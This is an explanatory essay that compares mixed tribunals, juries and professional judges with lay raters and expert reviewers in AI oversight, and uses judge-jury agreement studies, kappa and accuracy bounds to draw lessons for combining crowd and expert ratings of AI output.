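# Mixed tribunals of lay and professional judges, and what they suggest for combining crowd and expert oversight of AI

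## What is a mixed tribunal, and how does it resemble the oversight of AI?

A mixed tribunal is a court in which professional judges and ordinary citizens hear a case, deliberate and vote together. The citizens, called lay judges, have no legal training, keep their normal jobs and sit in court a few days a year. Germany, France, Sweden and Japan have such courts. Since at least the early 1970s, researchers have asked how often the two kinds of judge agree and who gives way when they disagree.

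Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem. They pay many people without special training to say which of two AI answers is better, and far fewer doctors, lawyers, biologists and security specialists to examine answers that call for professional knowledge. Someone then has to decide how much each group's judgement counts and whether the two groups should ever discuss a case together. Courts have tried several arrangements, some for more than a century.

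Almost two-thirds of countries rely on lay people to judge criminal cases, according to *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research. The mixed tribunal is the usual form in the European Union. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans, 2023) found mixed tribunals in the criminal courts of 18 member states and juries in five (Austria and Sweden have both). These figures count countries, not cases, so they overstate how much judging citizens do. Poland is one of the 18, but lay judges take part in less than 0.6% of its criminal proceedings.

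### Four ways of using citizens in court

In an American criminal trial, a jury of up to twelve citizens decides, without a judge in the room, whether the accused is guilty. The judge runs the trial, rules on questions of law and instructs the jurors on the law before they deliberate. If they convict, the judge usually sets the sentence. The jurors give no reasons for their verdict and serve for only one case.

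In Germany's lower criminal courts, one professional judge and two lay judges decide guilt and sentence together, and the lay judges' votes also count on points of law and procedure. According to Machura's (2016) *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, an overview for foreign readers, joint deliberation widens what citizens may decide but also gives the professional judge a chance to influence them, sometimes unduly.

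When South Korea introduced lay participation in 2008, it compromised by making the jury advisory. The jurors give a verdict and may recommend a sentence, but the judge decides the law, the final verdict and the punishment. According to Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues, in *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*, South Korea stopped short of a binding verdict because the constitution gives defendants a right to trial by a judge and because many people doubted that jurors would be competent. The jurors do not work entirely apart from the judge, since if they cannot agree unanimously, they must consult the presiding judge before they may decide by majority.

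In England and Wales, lay magistrates sit without a professional judge. In panels of two or three, they decide whether the accused is guilty and pass sentence. A legal adviser advises them on questions of law and joins them in the deliberation room. Hans and colleagues, citing a 2005 source, report that lay magistrates and district judges, their professional counterparts, together handle about 98% of criminal cases.

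Courts that include citizens differ mainly in whether citizens and professionals talk before they decide and in whose decision stands when they disagree. An American jury deliberates alone, and its acquittal is final. A Korean jury also deliberates largely alone, but the judge may set its verdict aside. A German lay judge talks with the professional from the start and then has a vote of equal weight.

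### One German case, from charge to judgment

Suppose the police in Berlin suspect a man of a string of thefts. The prosecution leads the investigation and, if it thinks a conviction is likely, sends the court an indictment and the case file. The accused receives the indictment and may respond. A judge then decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. Lay judges take no part in any of this. By the time they see the case, the police, the prosecutor and a judge have each had a chance to drop it, which is one reason the members of a German bench often agree.

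Under Germany's *Courts Constitution Act*, the likely sentence determines who hears a criminal case. A single professional judge tries less serious offences when the expected sentence is no more than two years in prison. If the prosecution expects about three years for the thefts, the case goes to one professional judge and two lay judges. If the expected sentence is above four years, the case goes to a higher court, where two lay judges sit with two or three professional judges.

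The three members of the bench start the trial with unequal knowledge. The presiding judge has read the file and used it to plan the hearing. The lay judges usually have not seen it, and what they learn beforehand depends on the presiding judge, who may give them a neutral outline, an unhelpful remark or nothing. The *RiStBV*, Germany's guidelines for criminal proceedings, forbid the court to show lay judges the indictment, but in long or difficult cases the court may give them a copy of the charge itself for the duration of the trial.

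The restriction rests on the principle that a German criminal court may base its judgment only on what came out in the open hearing, and some jurists fear that the file would prejudice anyone who reads it. But the same worry should apply to professional judges. Machura argues that any remedy for bias should cover both groups, and that lay judges remain at a disadvantage as long as only the professionals can prepare. Higher courts and the leading legal commentary have moved towards letting lay judges read the file, though practice has changed less.

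*Das Schöffenamt* (2023), a guide for new lay judges from Berlin's justice ministry, the Senatsverwaltung für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz, describes the hearing. The presiding judge checks that everyone is present and establishes the identity of the accused. The prosecutor reads out the charge, and the accused may answer it or stay silent. The court then hears witnesses and experts, examines documents and photographs, and occasionally visits the scene. The presiding judge normally questions witnesses first, and the lay judges may also ask questions, provided that these concern the matter and do not reveal an opinion. A lay judge who expresses annoyance at the accused risks exclusion for bias, which may cause the whole trial to collapse. After the evidence, the prosecution and defence sum up, and the accused speaks last.

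The bench then withdraws to deliberate in secret. It must first decide whether the man committed the thefts, and it has to acquit if a reasonable doubt remains. It turns to the punishment only if it finds him guilty. Any decision against the accused on guilt or punishment needs two of the three votes, so the two lay judges could in principle convict or acquit over the professional judge's objection. In practice they seldom oppose the professional judge, who usually dominates the discussion. The presiding judge announces the judgment in public and explains it orally. The professional judge then writes the reasons without the lay judges, normally within five weeks.

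### Why courts want lay members at all

Courts bring in citizens for three reasons, and each calls for a different sort of person. The best-known reason is to bring the community's values into decisions that take more than reading a statute, such as whether a threat was serious or whether a punishment fits the deed. Professional judges share an education, a career and a social position, while lay judges from the general population bring a wider range of experience. The lay judges in the German theft case above are of this kind.

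Other courts use lay judges who have knowledge that lawyers lack. German juvenile courts look for people with experience in raising or educating young people, and German commercial courts use people from business. In Norway, professional judges can appoint expert lay members in complicated economic crime cases. Such a judge is "lay" only with regard to the law, and may well know more about the subject in dispute than anyone else on the bench.

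Labour courts use lay judges for a third purpose, to represent interests. In Austria, one lay judge represents employers and another represents employees, and they sit with a trained judge. The lay judges give both sides of a recurrent conflict a voice in how the law develops, and nobody expects them to be a cross-section of the public. The purposes overlap in practice, since a personnel manager or a union official also knows a good deal about working life.

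Another, more mundane argument for lay judges is that they make group decisions affordable. A group has to give reasons and test assumptions in a way that a single judge does not, but the state cannot afford several professional judges for every moderately serious case.

The harm in giving untrained people a vote depends on what they are asked to judge. Machura cites an experienced German judge who considers lay judges as qualified as professionals to understand what happened and to decide on a punishment within the legal limits. The judge thinks professionals are better at fitting the facts to the letter of the law. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests a useful way to divide the work. AI oversight could be divided in much the same way, with lay people judging whether an answer is clear or insulting and experts checking whether the drug dose in it is correct.

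### How lay and expert judgement enter an AI system

A chatbot learns most of its language and knowledge from a vast body of text, but that training does not determine which of many possible answers people would want. To find out, developers collect preference data. The chatbot produces two or more answers to the same request, and a lay rater, meaning a person without relevant professional training, picks the best one, usually with written guidelines from the developer. Each record contains the request, the answers and the choice. A large project gathers many thousands of these records from many lay raters, who together make up the crowd.

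No crowd could rate every answer that a system produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for it. This reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. A common method goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the score of answer A exceeds the score of answer B by d, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

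P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then lets the AI system write new answers, has the reward model score them, and changes the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the system from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the choices directly. Developers now also use AI models, called AI judges, to rate answers in place of people.

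Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers and seven choose A. The best-fitting lead for A is then about 0.85 points. The three votes for B make that lead smaller but have no other effect. The raters' reasons aren't recorded, so a rater who chose A because it was accurate and one who chose it because it was friendly leave identical records. An American jury also gives its verdict without reasons, but its members have to argue with each other first.

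Expert reviewers, who have professional knowledge of the subject and assess AI output, come in at other points. Before release, a physician may check medical answers for errors or write the criteria by which others will grade them, and a biologist may test whether the system would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Security specialists try to get around the system's safeguards. Their findings can lead to further training, a filter on certain requests or a delayed release. After release, experts examine complaints, samples of conversations and incidents, and what they learn goes into new guidelines and the next round of tests. The company's management normally decides whether to release the system, a role with no exact counterpart on a bench of judges.

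Lay raters influence a large number of answers because the reward model applies a version of their preferences to every answer it scores. Expert reviewers, who often never meet the lay raters, see far fewer answers, but one of their findings may be enough to stop a product.

### Matching the parts

| In court | In the oversight of AI |
|---|---|
| Juror or lay judge | Lay rater |
| Professional judge | Expert reviewer |
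| Statutes and the judge's instructions | The developer's rating guidelines |
| Case file and evidence | The request, the answers and any background material |
| Jury and judge deciding apart | Lay raters and expert reviewers rating the same answers separately |
| Advisory jury | Crowd ratings that experts or managers may set aside |
| Lay magistrates with a legal adviser | Crowd ratings that go straight into training, under guidelines that experts helped to write |
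| Mixed tribunal | Lay raters and expert reviewers discussing an answer and recording one decision |

In AI oversight, crowd and expert raters usually work separately, much like a jury and a judge who form their opinions of the same case apart. Joint review, the counterpart of the mixed tribunal, is less familiar. The table compares only roles and procedures, and courts differ from AI oversight in other ways. For example, a court decides what happens to one accused person, whereas a batch of ratings shapes answers to millions of people.

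Comparing AI oversight with mixed tribunals can supply hypotheses but cannot prove them. For example, lay judges in German administrative courts, unlike those in the criminal courts, have a recognised right to study the case file. Machura surveyed 301 of them in 2000 and found that those who had read at least part of the file more often won acceptance for an opinion that differed from a professional judge's. Reading the file may have helped, or confident and diligent people may both read more and argue better, and a survey of this kind cannot fully separate the two explanations. The finding suggests that lay members of a joint panel overseeing AI would carry more weight if they received the same background material as the experts. A developer could test this by giving the full material to the lay members of half its panels, chosen at random, and comparing how often lay members change the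 result.

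## How often do juries and judges agree, and does agreement show they are right?

A mixed tribunal gives a single judgment after a secret deliberation, so outsiders rarely learn what its lay judges would have decided alone. Jury trials are easier to study because the judge hears the same witnesses as the jurors and can write down a verdict without talking to them. Researchers can then calculate the agreement rate, the share of trials in which the two verdicts match. It was between 70% and 80% in two American studies almost fifty years apart. In South Korea it is above 90%, but judges and jurors there do not decide entirely independently.

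Comparing conviction rates in courts with and without citizens would be simpler, but those courts may hear different cases. *What Difference Does a Jury Make?* (Hans, 2012) gives the example of France, where the conviction rate rose after the Vichy regime turned the jury into a mixed court. The professional judges may have pushed for convictions, but a change in the law, procedure or choice of cases could also have raised the rate.

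South Korean figures raise the same doubt. Han and Park report in *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials of Korea* that judges acquitted on the main charges in 8.4% of jury trials during the first four years, while panels of professional judges sitting without a jury acquitted in 3.3% of cases. But Korean defendants get a jury only if they ask for one, and those with a good chance of acquittal may be more likely to ask. Comparing the jury's verdict with the judge's in the same trial avoids this problem.

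### Kalven and Zeisel's 3,576 trials

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago sent questionnaires to judges across the United States. They asked the judges to describe jury trials they had presided over, report each jury's verdict, and say what verdict they would have given without a jury. The resulting book, *The American Jury* (1966), covers 3,576 criminal trials before 555 judges.

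| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, with both favoring acquittal in 14% and conviction in 64%. In the other 22%, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted about six times as often as the reverse.

The rate of agreement between judges and juries depends on what counts as the same verdict. Many defendants face several charges, and a judge and a jury may both convict a defendant, but of different offences. When Kalven and Zeisel required agreement on the specific charge, the rate fell to about 70%.

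The juries gave real verdicts, but the judges only answered a questionnaire, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone was imprisoned or released. The statistician Bruce Spencer notes in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007) that a trial without a jury might have gone differently from the start, for example in how the lawyers questioned witnesses. Some judges may also have tried to guess the jury's verdict instead of giving their own, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

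Kalven and Zeisel's sample of about 8,000 trials included civil cases as well as criminal ones. In personal injury claims, judge and jury agreed on who should win 79% of the time, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, a later comparison of jurors, judges and lawyers. That is almost exactly the criminal rate, but when they disagreed, juries were no more likely than judges to side with the injured person. This makes it less likely that criminal juries are lenient because juries are generally soft on whoever has the weaker case. Their leniency may have more to do with the demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which does not apply in civil trials, or with sympathy for a person who might go to prison.

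When civil juries found for the injured person, they awarded on average 20% more than the judge would have. The agreement rate for verdicts does not measure differences in the size of awards.

### Four courts in 2000 and 2001

Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) were the first to repeat the criminal study on a comparable plan, decades later, in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*. They used data from Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The National Center for State Courts had gathered the data for a study of hung juries, meaning juries that cannot reach the agreement the law requires for a verdict. It picked Los Angeles and Washington partly because people there were worried about hung juries, and some other courts refused to take part. The four courts are therefore not a representative sample of American courts.

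The trials were for serious, non-capital crimes. When the jury retired, court staff gave questionnaires to the judge and the lawyers. The judge was to record a verdict before the jury returned, so that the jury's decision would not influence it. The jurors filled in their own questionnaires afterwards, so the researchers had the jurors' own views of the evidence, whereas Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' impressions of what juries had thought.

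Response rates were good for a survey of this kind. Judges returned questionnaires in 91% of 401 trials, and about 80% of jurors returned theirs. Of the 382 usable cases, 318 allowed a comparison between judge and jury. The others lacked a hypothetical verdict from the judge, or the jury had convicted on some charges and acquitted on others, so that its verdict could not be classed overall as a conviction or an acquittal.

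By Kalven and Zeisel's method, judge and jury agreed in 75% of these trials, close enough to the earlier 78% that the difference could be chance. In 19% of trials only the judge would have convicted, the same as in the 1950s, and in 6% only the jury convicted, up from 3%. So juries were still more lenient than judges, though less consistently. Agreement hardly changed, even though Eisenberg and colleagues had expected that it might fall because juries had become much more representative of the population since the 1950s and judges had changed less.

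Agreement varied widely between the courts, from 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Juries in Maricopa County were not more lenient than judges in these trials. They convicted in six trials where the judge would have acquitted and acquitted in three where the judge would have convicted, but these numbers are too small to show a real tendency either way.

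Judges and juries may agree less often in the Bronx than in Los Angeles because different kinds of cases go to trial there, not because their views differ more. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors there will choose different cases to bargain over and to try. Having the judge and jury decide the same cases removes this problem when comparing them with each other, but not when comparing cities.

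### What to do with hung juries

A hung jury neither convicts nor acquits, so it cannot straightforwardly agree or disagree with the judge. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of hung juries as acquittals and half as convictions, which means that half of them count as agreeing with the judge, whatever the judge decided. One can also count every hung jury as disagreeing with the judge, or leave those trials out. The data from both studies allow all three methods.

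| Treatment of hung juries | Kalven and Zeisel | Four courts |
|---|---|---|
| Count as no agreement | 75% | 70% |
| Split evenly between acquittal and conviction | 78% | 75% |
| Leave out | 80% | 77% |

The choice matters more in the later study because more of its juries hung, 8.8% against 5.5%. None of the three is wrong. It makes sense to include hung juries when measuring how often replacing the jury with a judge would have changed the outcome, since a judge would have decided those cases. A measure of how often verdicts are correct has to leave them out, because a hung jury gives no verdict to assess.

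### How much agreement would chance produce?

Some of the 78% agreement would be expected by chance, because judges and juries both favored conviction in most of these trials. A judge and a jury who ignored the evidence and convicted at random, each at their usual rate, would still agree often. Kappa measures how far actual agreement exceeds this chance level. It is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect.

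Kalven and Zeisel's table contains everything needed to work it out. Judges would have acquitted in 14% + 3% = 17% of trials and convicted in 83%. Juries acquitted in 14% + 19% = 33% and convicted in 67%. Two random deciders with these habits would both acquit in 0.17 × 0.33 = 5.6% of trials and both convict in 0.83 × 0.67 = 55.6%, so chance alone gives an agreement of 61.2%. Kappa is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

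kappa = (0.78 − 0.612) / (1 − 0.612) ≈ 0.43

Agreement between judge and jury was thus a little under halfway from chance to perfect. On this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, excluded hung juries and obtained 0.47 for Kalven and Zeisel's trials and 0.38 for the four courts. Spencer cites a standard textbook that rates such values as only fair to poor.

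That assessment is a little harsh, because judges who would acquit in 17% of trials cannot agree perfectly with juries that acquit in 33%. Even if juries had acquitted everyone whom the judges would have acquitted, the two would have disagreed in 16% of trials, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.59. Most of the 22% disagreement therefore arises because juries acquit more often, rather than because judges and juries would acquit different defendants.

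Courts with similar raw agreement rates can also differ in kappa. Calculated from the counts that Eisenberg and colleagues give for each court, kappa is about 0.68 in Maricopa County and 0.57 in Los Angeles, although their agreement rates are almost identical. Fewer Los Angeles defendants were acquitted, so chance would have produced more agreement there. In the Bronx and Washington, kappa is only about 0.2, which is not far above chance. All four values are rough because there were fewer than 80 trials from each court.

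A judge and jury can agree on the verdict but differ on how strong the evidence is. If the judge thinks the case overwhelming and the jury thinks it just good enough, both will convict. In the four courts, judges and juries also rated how strongly the evidence favoured either side. Spencer grouped these ratings into weak, medium and strong evidence for conviction, and found that the judge's and jury's ratings fell into the same group in only 56% of trials, with a kappa of 0.22.

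### Why South Korean judges and juries agree more often

Of the three criminal studies, the one on South Korea's advisory juries found the highest agreement rate. *Judge‐Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2013) examined all jury trials from the first three years of the system. Judge and jury both convicted in 70.3% of cases and both acquitted in 21.1%, an agreement rate of 91.4%. The jury alone favored acquittal in 7.4% of cases and conviction in 1.2%, so here too juries were usually more lenient when the two disagreed. These figures give a kappa of about 0.77, far above the American values.

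In South Korea the judge's verdict is the real one, so this study does not have the weakness of the American ones. Its own weakness, which is probably worse, is that judge and jurors can influence each other, and this may explain some of their agreement. Jurors must consult the judge when they are not unanimous, and they may also ask to hear the judge's opinion at other times. The judge learns the jury's verdict before giving judgment. After a guilty verdict, judge and jurors discuss the sentence together.

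Court statistics for the first nine years suggest that this happens. The Korean journalist 신 (Shin Jong-cheol) reported that agreement rose from 87.5% in the first year to 92.5% in the ninth, and took this as a sign that judges had come to trust juries more. If that is right, the rate partly measures deference (adopting someone's judgement because of who they are rather than because of their reasons), so it is weaker evidence that judge and jury would have reached the same verdict separately. Agreement also varied by court, from 85.1% in Daejeon to 100% in Cheongju, where judge and jury agreed in all 66 jury trials.

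The mix of cases also raises the Korean agreement rate. In South Korea, a defendant who confesses still goes to trial and may have a jury, which can recommend a sentence. Han and Park found that the defendant had confessed to the main offence in 167 of the first 574 jury trials. Judge and jury have little to disagree about in such a case, at least on guilt. They differed in 54 of the 574 trials. If all 54 were among the 407 without a confession, they agreed in about 87% of those trials.

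Han and Park's counts also show how much kappa depends on the number of acquittals. Their overall agreement rate, 90.6%, is nearly the same as Kim and colleagues'. But they report that judges acquitted on the main charges in only 48 trials, or 8.4%, while the percentages from Kim and colleagues imply 22.3%. The two papers must be counting acquittals differently. If Han and Park counted the 48 acquittals and the 54 disagreements the same way, kappa falls from 0.77 to about 0.57, which is still higher than in the American studies, but by a much smaller margin.

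One difference works in the opposite direction. Korean juries, which have five, seven or nine members, can fall back on a majority vote, so they do not hang. The Korean figures therefore include close cases that an American researcher might leave out.

### From agreement to accuracy

A judge and jury who agree may both be wrong. In most trials nobody learns for certain whether the accused did it, so researchers cannot check whether the verdicts are correct. They can still use the agreement rate to put a limit on how accurate judge and jury can be.

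When a judge and jury disagree and only two verdicts are possible, one of them must be wrong. They disagreed in 22% of the trials Kalven and Zeisel studied, so together they made at least 22 errors per 100 trials. The less accurate of the two made at least half of those errors, so it was right in at most 89% of trials. In general, the limit is (1 + r)/2, where r is the agreement rate.

To reach 89%, judge and jury would have to be right every single time they agreed. This is hard to believe, since even two careful people who work separately will occasionally make the same mistake. Suppose that both have the same probability p of being right and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Hence

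0.78 = p² + (1 − p)²

and p is about 0.87. The equation has a second solution, 0.13. A judge and a jury who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often as a pair who were nearly always right, and nothing in the agreement rate distinguishes them. One has to assume that courts do better than a coin toss.

Spencer used this calculation for both American studies, leaving out hung juries. The 80% agreement rate in Kalven and Zeisel's trials gave an estimated jury accuracy of 89%, and the 77% rate in the four courts gave 87%. (The first figure matches the 89% limit above only by coincidence, since it comes from a different agreement rate.) By these estimates, about one jury verdict in nine was wrong in Kalven and Zeisel's trials, and about one in eight in the four courts.

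Spencer regards these figures as upper limits on the accuracy of juries, assuming that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and that the errors of judge and jury are either independent or tend to occur in the same trials. The estimate for juries in the four courts falls from 87% to 82% if judges are ten percentage points more accurate than juries, and rises to 92% if juries are ten points more accurate.

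Defenders of the jury will object to the assumption about judges. Judges know the law and may have information that the jury never hears, but a jury has up to twelve people who test each other's memory and reasoning. Spencer's statistical estimate is that judges are more accurate by two to five percentage points, but the margin of error easily includes no difference. If juries are more accurate, the calculation gives an upper limit on the accuracy of judges instead.

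### What happens when both make the same mistake

The assumption that judge and jury err independently matters more, because both hear the same evidence. If an eyewitness convincingly identifies the wrong man, both are likely to convict him. If the police never found the decisive fingerprint, both are likely to let a guilty person go. Their errors will therefore coincide far more often than independent errors would.

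If judge and jury agree in 78% of trials and are equally accurate, each is wrong while the other is right in 11% of trials. The accuracy of each is therefore 89% minus the percentage of trials in which both are wrong.

| Both wrong | Both right | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 89% |
| 1.6% (independent errors) | 76.4% | 87% |
| 5% | 73% | 84% |
| 10% | 68% | 79% |

An observer who sees only the two verdicts cannot tell these rows apart. If judge and jury are wrong together in one trial out of ten, each is wrong in about one trial out of five, yet they agree exactly as often as a pair who are each right 89% of the time.

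How common shared errors are depends on what one means by a correct verdict. Spencer calls a conviction correct in the material sense if the accused committed the crime, and in the procedural sense if the prosecution proved the crime to the standard the law requires. A judge and jury who both convicted the man whom the convincing eyewitness wrongly picked out were wrong in the material sense, but they may both have been right in the procedural sense, because the evidence before them left no reasonable doubt. Shared errors are therefore likely to be more common in the material sense, which is the one most people care about.

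If judges and juries made errors independently, the Korean agreement rate of 91.4% would imply an accuracy of about 95%. That estimate can be misleading because Korean judges and jurors exchange opinions, so we can't assume their errors are independent. If a judge follows a mistaken jury, or a mistaken judge persuades a jury, agreement rises without any gain in accuracy. For the same reason, high agreement inside a mixed tribunal, where the members talk throughout, would be weak evidence that its judgments are correct.

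The same arithmetic should apply to ratings of AI output, although this is an inference and not a finding from the courts. Suppose a chatbot invents a plausible legal precedent, and neither the lay rater nor the reviewing lawyer looks it up. Both rate the answer as good, and their agreement makes the developer more confident in a false statement.

### Judges and juries make different mistakes

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one, which no criminal court considers equally bad. Spencer therefore tried to estimate the two kinds of error separately for the four American courts. The judges' and juries' verdicts alone were not enough for this, so the estimates also used the ratings of the evidence.

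Spencer sorted 271 trials by the judge's verdict, the jury's verdict, and the rating that each gave to the evidence. The judge and jury each had two possible verdicts and three possible ratings, which makes 36 combinations. Spencer then assumed that every defendant has a true status, guilty or not guilty, which nobody observes. He looked for the error rates that would best reproduce how often each combination occurred. This method is called latent class analysis because the true status is a latent, or hidden, category.

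In Spencer's preferred version, juries were right in 83% of trials and judges in 88%. Out of 100 trials, juries convicted about 7 innocent people and acquitted about 10 guilty ones. Judges would have convicted 10 or 11 innocent people and acquitted only one guilty one. An innocent defendant had a 25% chance of being convicted by the jury and 37% by the judge, while a guilty defendant had a 14% chance of being acquitted by the jury and 2% by the judge.

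On these estimates, judges are slightly more accurate overall, but an innocent defendant is better off with a jury. For each wrongful conviction, the juries let about 1.4 guilty people go and the judges about 0.1. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Anyone who agrees might prefer the jury.

The estimated chance that a judge would convict an innocent defendant stayed at 37% when Spencer gave some trials extra weight to raise the juries' conviction rate from 69% to 83%, slightly above the judges' rate. This suggests that the method does not make judges look too ready to convict merely because juries acquit more often.

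Other checks were less reassuring. In five trials the jury rated the evidence for conviction as weak but convicted anyway, perhaps because some jurors misread the question. Without these five, the estimated chance that a jury would convict an innocent defendant drops from 25% to 17%. Spencer also had to assume that judge and jury err independently among cases with the same true status of the defendant and the same ratings of the evidence from each. A false but persuasive witness would violate that assumption too. Judge and jury are both supposed to acquit when proof is lacking, so the method's hidden "not guilty" category probably mixes people who did not commit the crime with people against whom the evidence was weak.

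Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair's earlier analysis of Kalven and Zeisel's data gave very different estimates. It covered only burglary and car theft and assumed that error rates were the same for both crimes. Spencer reports that they estimated that juries convicted fewer than 1% of innocent defendants and that judges convicted none. But the standard error on the figure for judges was 40 percentage points, so the true rate could have been far higher. The estimates may differ from those for the four courts because those courts heard a mixture of felonies, or because one of the methods is badly off, and the data cannot settle which.

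I trust the limits of 87% and 89% more than any separate estimate of the rate of wrongful convictions, because the limits need fewer assumptions.

 The limits also have the advantage that anyone can recompute them from a single agreement rate.

Spencer's main proposal for better estimates is to get a third opinion on each trial, for instance from a retired judge who watches from the public seats. With three sets of verdicts, researchers could study how often errors coincide, which they cannot do with two. Including trials in which the truth later comes out, for example through DNA, would help even more. Courts seldom learn the truth this way, and juror privacy rules in the four-court study prevented researchers from following up its cases. AI developers can more easily check against known answers, at least for factual questions. They can mix answers they already know to be right or wrong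 into the material that lay raters and expert reviewers assess separately, and count how often both groups miss the same error.

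## In which cases do lay people and judges decide differently?

Judges and juries disagree about guilt mostly when the evidence is mixed. Lay people who sentence offenders are about as severe as professional judges or slightly more lenient, contrary to what one would expect from opinion polls. Lay people set higher damages for injuries than judges do, and the amounts they choose vary more.

### Close evidence and the jury's sympathies

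Kalven and Zeisel asked judges who disagreed with a verdict why they thought the jury had reached it, then sorted and weighted the answers. By their count, different views of the evidence explained 54% of the disagreement, and the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law explained 40%. Differences in the lawyers' skill explained another 4%, and facts that only the judge knew explained 2%.

Kalven and Zeisel thought that the two main causes of disagreement work together. Suppose a man stands trial for hitting a neighbour who had tormented him for years. If three bystanders describe an unprovoked attack, the jury will probably convict, however sorry it feels for him. If the bystanders contradict each other, the jurors are left in doubt, and their sympathy inclines them to acquit. According to this liberation hypothesis, close evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments, while a judge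 with the same doubts keeps to the law.

The hypothesis depends on judges' guesses about jurors, which are not especially accurate. In *Liberation Reconsidered*, Farrell and Givelber (2010) checked the predictions that judges in the four-court study made before the verdict. The judges were right 81% of the time, but juries convicted in almost a third of the trials where the judge expected an acquittal.

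Farrell and Givelber also had the jurors' own answers for 289 trials. Disagreement clustered in close cases. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 31% of the trials they considered close and in under 4% of the rest.

The answers about sentiment fit the hypothesis less well. Juries that acquitted against the judge's view rated the law and the legally correct outcome as less fair than did juries that convicted with the judge's agreement (2.80 against 2.22 on a seven-point scale of unfairness). But they reported slightly less sympathy and concern for the defendant (2.98 against 3.32). Jurors answered after the trial, when those who had convicted had more reason to worry about what would happen to the defendant, so I would give the second result little weight. Farrell and Givelber concluded that legal and non-legal considerations affect both judges and juries, in a more complicated pattern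 than Kalven and Zeisel proposed.

Sympathy is also hard to separate from evidence. Gastwirth and Sinclair reanalysed Kalven and Zeisel's data and found that judges reported jury sympathy much more often for defendants without a criminal record. These defendants can testify without the prosecution bringing up their past, and in the four courts most of them testified. Some of what the judges called sympathy may have been the effect of hearing the defendant's side.

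Givelber and Farrell (2008), in *Judges and Juries*, asked what sways juries but not judges. They found that juries were more willing to acquit when the defence called a witness, when the defendant had no criminal record, and when the defendant had refused to plead guilty because they said they were innocent. These factors had little effect on judges. In the 289 trials studied, juries acquitted against the judge's view 23% of the time when the defence called a witness other than the defendant, and 11% of the time when it did not. They did so for 30% of defendants without a record and 14% of those with one.

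All three features should be more common among innocent defendants, so juries that respond to them are not obviously ignoring the law. But guilty people also have friends who will testify for them. A judge who has heard many false alibis may be right to discount the next one, or may no longer be considering each alibi on its merits.

### A higher bar for conviction

Juries may want more proof than judges do. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this with evidence ratings from the four courts. They classed ratings of 1 and 2 on the 7-point scale as weak evidence for conviction, 3 to 5 as medium, and 6 and 7 as strong. The percentages below come from their counts.

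| Evidence for conviction | Who rated it | Trials | Judge would convict | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Judge | 26 | 27% | 46% |
| Weak | Jury | 29 | 41% | 17% |
| Medium | Judge | 149 | 78% | 61% |
| Medium | Jury | 149 | 79% | 61% |
| Strong | Judge | 113 | 99% | 87% |
| Strong | Jury | 97 | 97% | 98% |

In medium cases, judges were readier to convict by 17 or 18 percentage points, and it made no difference whose rating one used.

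Judges acquitted more often than juries when the judge thought the evidence was weak, but less often when the jury thought so. Any two people with different impressions of the same trials would produce this reversal, because the trials that one of them finds weak are also the ones in which that person is likely to acquit. The figures therefore don't show that judges are especially careful with weak cases, and each group has fewer than 30 trials.

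Eisenberg and colleagues entered every trial into a statistical model twice, once with the judge's verdict and once with the jury's. They held constant the strength of the evidence, the make-up of the jury, the type of charge and the court. Having the judge decide still raised the probability of conviction by at least 12%. The gap also appeared in nearly all models that used the prosecutors' or defence lawyers' ratings of the evidence, though not in Maricopa County when they analysed that court alone.

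A little arithmetic shows how far a difference in standards can go. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that the defendant is guilty with probability p. Convicting then has an expected harm of k(1 − p) and acquitting has an expected harm of p, so convicting does less harm when

p > k / (k + 1)

Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal will convict when more than 80% sure of guilt, and that threshold rises to 90% if they think it is nine times as bad.

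Suppose a judge with the 80% threshold and a jury with the 90% threshold hear the same 100 trials and always agree on the probability of guilt. Say it is below 80% in 15 trials, between 80% and 90% in 20, and above 90% in 65. The judge convicts 85 defendants and the jury 65. They reach different verdicts in 20 trials, about as often as Kalven and Zeisel found, even though they agree about the evidence in every trial.

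In this example the jury is always the lenient one. Real juries sometimes convict a defendant whom the judge would acquit, so different thresholds cannot fully explain the disagreements. Judge and jury must also read some of the evidence differently. The liberation hypothesis could explain these convictions, since jurors who dislike a defendant might settle a doubt against that person. But in Farrell and Givelber's data, the juries that convicted against the judge's view reported the most sympathy and concern (3.51), though there were only 18 such trials.

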